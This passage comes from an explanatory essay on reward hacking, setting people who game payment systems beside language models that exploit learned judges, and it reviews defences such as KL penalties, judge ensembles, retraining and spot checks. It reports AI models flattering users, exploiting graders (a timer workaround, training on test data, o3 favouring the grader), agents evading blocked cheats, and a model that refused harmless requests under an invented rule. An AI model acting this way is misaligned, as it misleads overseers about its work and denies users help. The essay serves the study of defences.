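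Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' liking for flattery could have improved both the reward and the test result. OpenAI's automated tests also generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

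OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### A reward for goblins

A second case took much longer to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI saw the increase that month but didn't consider it alarming. It looked again a few months later, when GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and similar creatures even more often.

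The cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI compared answers to the same prompts with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward tended to favour answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 80 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

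The habit also spread beyond the setting that OpenAI had rewarded. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI had also used answers from its models as examples for later training, and the examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but still had to tell GPT-5.5 to avoid the subject in Codex, its coding tool.

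Goblins did little harm, but this is clearer evidence than the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI traced the habit to a particular reward.

### Exploited graders in the newest models

Developers also report reward hacking in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the June card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reports that in coding tasks with a high risk of grader exploitation, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and it puts the actively exploitative share at 6%. Anthropic presumably chose these tasks because they were risky, so the figures don't apply to its training as a whole.

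An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found two new ways to exploit graders during evaluations, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its system card. When asked to speed up a training program, it moved the computation into a function that the timer didn't cover. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them.

Models can now also reason explicitly about the grader. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models saved during training did this without special prompting. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 information about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. Rogero also reports that when Alibaba's Qwen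 team blocked GitHub actions that coding agents had used to cheat, the agents tried other commands.

Many of the graders in these reports are ordinary programs, such as software tests and timers. The reports are good evidence that large models exploit weaknesses in whatever scores them, but they show less about how often models succeed in exploiting a learned judge.

### From small models to large ones

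The exact counts from the two 2026 experiments probably won't carry over to large models. They depend on the models, the learning rate and the absence of a KL penalty. Both experiments used only mathematics problems and trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Newer judges avoid many of the crude flaws. Lyu and colleagues tested two judges released in 2026. One, with 35 billion parameters, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but accepted each of the other patterns on at most 3.2%. The other, with 27 billion parameters, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%.

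Fluent but wrong answers may be a more lasting problem. Even Wang's 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training. That judge had to answer immediately, and one that reasons first might catch more errors. Wang cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which models trained against reasoning judges also scored well with a better judge, but partly by writing answers that exploited that judge's weaknesses too.

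A model can exploit a large judge even in a study that wasn't designed to produce exploitation. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a single case, in which a model exploited GPT-4o, which had the correct answers available when marking the model's. This didn't happen again after the researchers switched to a simpler judge.

Evidence on whether the trained model's size matters is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it had little effect, but they compared only two sizes. They also warned that their formulas might fail once models could actively manipulate a judge, which their own models were too weak to do. The newer reports of models reasoning about graders suggest that this warning now applies. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more often, though each found an exception in one family of models. Rogero also cites a third study that found the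 opposite, but is more confident that capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Anthropic said in a 2026 statement that reward hacking in training becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

Exposure should still matter in larger models, but it will be harder to measure. Lyu and colleagues knew their 14 patterns in advance, while a large model may produce others that nobody has listed. A model that can infer what a particular grader checks may also produce a trick that was absent from thousands of sampled answers. A longer training run also gives rare patterns more chances to receive their first few hundred rewards.

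True quality is also harder to measure outside mathematics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against one judge, then checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different families to depend less on any one judge.

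## Which defences carry over to learned judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used a separate panel of judges, which serves the same purpose as the laboratory tests that checked Medicare diagnoses. Whether other defences carry over depends partly on how closely a trained model's response to a reward resembles a person's response to a payment. In one simple case, both responses follow the same formula.

### One formula for people and models

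Suppose each answer has a few measurable features, such as its length or how confident it sounds, and that these follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record which features rise and fall together. The judge adds up the features with weights w, and developers apply a KL penalty of strength λ (called β earlier). If training moves the average answer by m, the average score rises by w·m. As long as the spread stays the same, the KL divergence is ½mᵀΣ⁻¹m, so the algorithm maximises

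w·m − (λ/2)mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

The maximum is at m = Σw/λ. Changing the spread would increase the penalty without raising the average score, so the best solution keeps it unchanged. This is the human response formula, C⁻¹b, with w in place of b and λΣ⁻¹ as the cost matrix.

Training therefore most easily moves the features that the model already varies. Suppose confidence and accuracy are independent features with variances of 1 and 0.01. If the judge gives each a weight of 1 and λ is 0.5, training raises confidence by 2 and accuracy by only 0.02. A feature that never varies can't move, just as a pattern with no exposure can't earn a reward.

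A shift like this is a different problem for a developer, who wants better answers, than for a payer, who wants accurate scores and can subtract a shift that is the same for everyone. Suppose readers gain 1 from each unit of accuracy and lose 0.1 from each unit of unearned confidence. True quality in the example then falls by 0.18, even though the judge's score rises by 2.02. Doubling λ halves the fall to 0.09, but no value of λ turns it into a gain, because the penalty changes how far the model moves but not the direction.

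Real answers aren't normally distributed and real judges aren't linear, so the formula is only a rough guide. For instance, it can't produce the rise and later fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed, which requires a judge whose errors grow as answers move away from those it was trained on.

### Tests of the KL penalty

Neither Wang nor Lyu and colleagues used a KL penalty, so only the length of the training run limited how far their models could move. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty improved true quality no more than stopping early did, but newer results are mixed.

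In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program checked the answers and set the reward. In others, a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters did this after being given the correct answer. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

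| Trained model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When trained with the judge and no penalty, the larger model almost stopped solving problems. Models had learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, but under the more reliable program it lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 percentage points. Gradient regularisation did better in every row. It steers training away from solutions where a tiny change in the model's parameters would sharply change the reward, on the theory that a judge's errors often form narrow peaks. Ackermann and colleagues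 warn that it could also favour a broad error, if a judge has one.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar drawback in a case where training without the penalty would have made accepted errors rarer. Raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps a model close to its original mix of right and wrong accepted answers, which helps only if training would have made the mix worse.

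The least encouraging test is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as true quality and trained smaller judges to imitate them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, both without a KL penalty and with penalties of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. The model hacked the reward in much the same way at every strength. By contrast, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found more reward hacking when the penalty was small, mostly short answers with little reasoning.

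These strengths aren't directly comparable, because the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards. Choosing a good λ also requires a trustworthy measure of true quality, and a developer who has one could use it in other ways.

### Feedback that training can't do without

Microsoft slowed attackers by not telling them which clicks it had rejected. A developer can't copy this because the training algorithm learns from each answer's score, so withholding the scores would also stop useful learning.

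A developer can instead keep a second measure out of the reward and use it to check whether the model is improving. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel's scores this way when they trained models on medical and science questions. The reward came from either a weak judge, which agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, or a strong one, which agreed on 92%. Under the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Under the strong judge, the two rose together, so the reward alone would have made both runs look successful.

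The second measure has to make different mistakes from the first. Liu and colleagues also trained models against judges that reason before giving a score. After 700 to 1,000 training steps, the models' scores from gpt-oss-120b, which had taught the judges but otherwise played no part in the training, climbed steeply, but their answers were worthless. In 100 examples that the researchers read, one model refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule against them and praised its own refusal. GPT-4.1, which had no connection with the training, preferred this model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. gpt-oss-120b still missed the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions specifically to catch it.

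### Retraining the judge

In payment systems, retraining works best when the operator keeps the old data, and the same seems to be true of judges. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small model in four rounds. In each round, they used a large judge in place of human raters to compare the current model's answers to 1,000 instructions. They then fitted a new judge. Judges fitted to the comparisons from every round worked better than those fitted only to the latest. Björkegren and colleagues had found the same in a simulation.

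In the first round, true quality fell below its starting level once the model had moved far enough from its original behaviour. By the fourth round, quality stayed above that level even when the model had moved a long way. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by going back to the original model at the start of each round. When they continued from the latest model, models that had badly overfitted to an early judge rarely recovered. Restoring the original model erases any tricks learned in earlier rounds, but a payer can't do the same with people, because someone who has learned to fake an input still knows how after the rule changes.

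*Cooper* (2025) updates the judge during training instead of between rounds. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 54.93% accuracy on mathematics tests before training. Its accuracy fell to 38.91% after training against a fixed judge, but rose to 58.02% with the updated one. Training against a program that checked answers by rule brought it to 57.48%, so the updated judge adds little where such a program exists.

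Updating a judge helps only if the update brings in new information about quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model acted as its own judge. Its reward rose with the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the answer to "Is the answer correct?" The judge changed with every step because it was also the model being trained. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 30% to over 90%, a much better start than in Wang's experiments. But with further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer must be right.

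### Several judges at once

Microsoft scored clicks by machine, website and advertiser, so an attacker who looked normal on one score might stand out on another. Using several judges follows the same reasoning. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of judges often reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that flaws shared by every judge remain exploitable.

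Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula to show why. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J).

With σ² = 1 and independent errors, four judges reduce the variance to 0.25. If the correlation is 0.5, four judges reduce it only to 0.625, and 100 judges reduce it to 0.505. At that correlation, no number of judges can reduce the variance more than two independent judges would. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. If the judges are unbiased, the loss from using n judges instead of true quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many judges halve it. Shared flaws limit this improvement.

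Disagreement between judges is also an unreliable warning, because judges that all overrate confident answers by the same amount will still agree. Afrin and Shihab proved that the scores alone can't reveal such a shared error. Comparisons between neighbouring rain gauges had the same weakness when someone blocked several gauges at once.

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four judges: the model being trained and three fixed models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found empty phrases that most of the judges accepted. Wolf and colleagues averaged the judges from successive rounds and found no significant gain over using the latest judge alone. Averaging helped more when the judges were larger.

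Models from different developers evidently share many weaknesses, perhaps because they learned from similar text. A language model judge is less likely to share mistakes with a program that runs the answer's code than with another language model.

### Checks against true answers

The most successful defence in these experiments, and one of the least demanding, was to show the judge the true answer for a small share of the training problems. Rentschler and Roberts found that accuracy remained stable throughout the longer run when 10% of problems were checked this way, and slipped only slightly when 1% were.

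Such rare checks may have been enough because of the form of the reward, which was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to "Yes". If a payer checks one case in 100, a cheat who weighs the odds will stop only if the penalty is at least 99 times the gain. A logarithm can produce a penalty of about that size. In an invented example, a trick raises the probability from 90% to 99%, which adds 0.095 to the reward. If the judge sees the true answer and lowers the probability to 0.01%, the reward is −9.2. Over 100 problems, 99 such gains and one such loss roughly cancel out. Rentschler and Roberts offer a simpler explanation, that the checked problems anchor the judge's idea of correctness.

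Giving a judge the true answer doesn't help if the judge doesn't use it. The judge that Ackermann and colleagues used was always given the answer, and so were the judges that accepted a lone "{" in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. A program that compares two numbers is safer, but many tasks have no single right answer. Liu and colleagues gave a judge detailed marking criteria for each request, written by gpt-oss-120b. The judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the trained models still hacked the reward.

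Lenders and insurers can also wait for outcomes such as repayment. For a model, the nearest equivalent is what happens after someone uses its answer, such as whether code keeps working. These outcomes arrive too late to reward each answer during training, but they could inform the next round of training. The outcomes used should reflect what people needed and not only what they liked, since thumbs-up ratings appear to have encouraged GPT-4o's flattery.

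### Human review of samples

A click network's records can't show how many false clicks it accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved the equivalent for model training. Even if a developer keeps every question, answer, score and parameter, the record is compatible with all the accepted answers being right and with some being wrong. No method that relies on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. That includes the KL penalty, although it may work well in a particular case.

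Independently checking some of the accepted answers supplies the missing information. Moya and colleagues derived a correction that uses these checks to make wrong answers that the judge accepts less likely and correct answers more likely, provided the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the faulty reward. In their experiments, including one with a language model, checking only some of the answers was enough for both. The proof assumes that the judge never rejects a correct answer, which real judges sometimes do.

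Random checks should work better on a model than on a crowd of people. When a school system rereads 5% of its essays, catching one cheat does nothing about the others. The answers in a training run all come from one model, so a single bad answer can reveal a pattern. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, a random sample of 100 will include it 99.4% of the time. The developer can then correct the model.

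The reviewer still has to recognise the trick, and Pearson's raters often disagreed about whether an essay followed a template. Review is also slow compared with training. The main runs in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues took 4.8 hours on average, and each could produce 76,800 answers. Reading 1% of them at two minutes each would take about 26 hours, so training would have to pause for the reviewers or continue without them.

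### Dropping features and adding penalties

Medicare removed angina from its formula because plans recorded it too freely. In the earlier example, a judge that similarly gave no weight to confidence would leave confidence unchanged, and true quality would rise by 0.02 instead of falling by 0.18. But if confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.5, rewarding accuracy alone would still raise confidence by 0.1, and quality would rise by only 0.01.

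A learned judge doesn't come with a list of feature weights to edit. *IR³* (2026) tries to reconstruct one by working out which features a trained model's reward favoured, then separates the legitimate features from those open to hacking. Developers can then retrain the model on the legitimate features alone, or penalise the others or cap their effect on the score. They can also reinforce the model's existing good answers. These methods all depend on sorting the features correctly, which is difficult when a feature such as length can be useful in one answer and padding in another.

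Blocking tricks one at a time is a weak defence by itself. After Lyu and colleagues blocked the first flaw a model exploited, the model exploited another within 10 to 20 more training steps. OpenAI had more success with its goblin problem by removing the faulty reward altogether.

Developers can also add a reward for something they want, but a model can over-optimise for that reward too. In the comparison of PPO, GRPO and DAPO, a larger reward for following the required format countered the drift towards very short answers. But the smaller model that Ackermann and colleagues trained with a reward computed by a program focused too much on format and too little on accuracy.

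Fines and prison deter people who have only heard about them. A penalty in training is a lower score, and it affects the model mainly through the answers that receive it, so penalising a trick the model has never tried does little to prevent it. If a detector decides when to apply the penalty, the detector becomes part of the reward, and the model can score higher by exploiting the detector's mistakes.

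### Where paid people and trained models differ

Some differences make the developer's task harder. A trained model has no money to lose and can't be imprisoned. It also makes attempts far faster. Michael Smith's bots needed a home, bank cards and years of work, while the weakest judges in Wang's study were halfway to accepting every wrong answer after about 1,200 attempts, or a few minutes of computing. A poverty score has about two dozen inputs, but a learned judge takes the whole text as input, and nobody can list in advance everything that might affect its judgement.

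Other differences favour the developer. A developer can keep and inspect every answer, while an insurer can't watch a rancher all day. The developer also chooses λ and can estimate Σ by sampling answers before training, whereas Björkegren and colleagues needed 19 weeks of payments to measure people's costs. Lyu and colleagues audited their judges in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

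A developer can also stop a run and restore an earlier version. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, whereas regulators took 13 years to settle with a company that rented out credit histories. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping in time avoids the collapse but leaves the judge's flaw in place. Knowing when to stop also requires a measure that the model hasn't learned to fool.

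### The case against the comparison

A critic could object that the shared formula proves very little, because maximising any linear reward minus a quadratic cost gives the same result. A person's cost is money, effort and risk, while a model's is a penalty that the developer invented. Many of the defences that worked on people relied on the law, on verified identities or on the price of running 500 computers, and none of these has a counterpart in training. On this view, a developer who studies rain gauges and credit scores will learn to be cautious but not what to build, and may expect years of warning when there are only minutes.

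The critic is right about speed and deterrence, and no rate or threshold from the payment cases should guide a training run. But the comparison yields testable predictions, and experiments have supported several. Keeping old data improved retraining for both simulated people and real models. When one trick was blocked, both exam candidates and models switched to another. Measures that shared a weakness failed together, and a small amount of independent ground truth helped more than additional scores of the same kind.

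The two cases may also be growing more alike, since newer models can reason about what a grader will reward, as people do. A stricter test would be to measure Σ and the judge's weights before training, predict how far each feature will move, and compare the predictions with the result, as Björkegren and colleagues did with phone habits. Lyu and colleagues took a first step by correctly predicting the first exploited flaw in six runs. The judges' flaws were real, but the runs involved one small model, which they had first trained to produce the exploited patterns occasionally.
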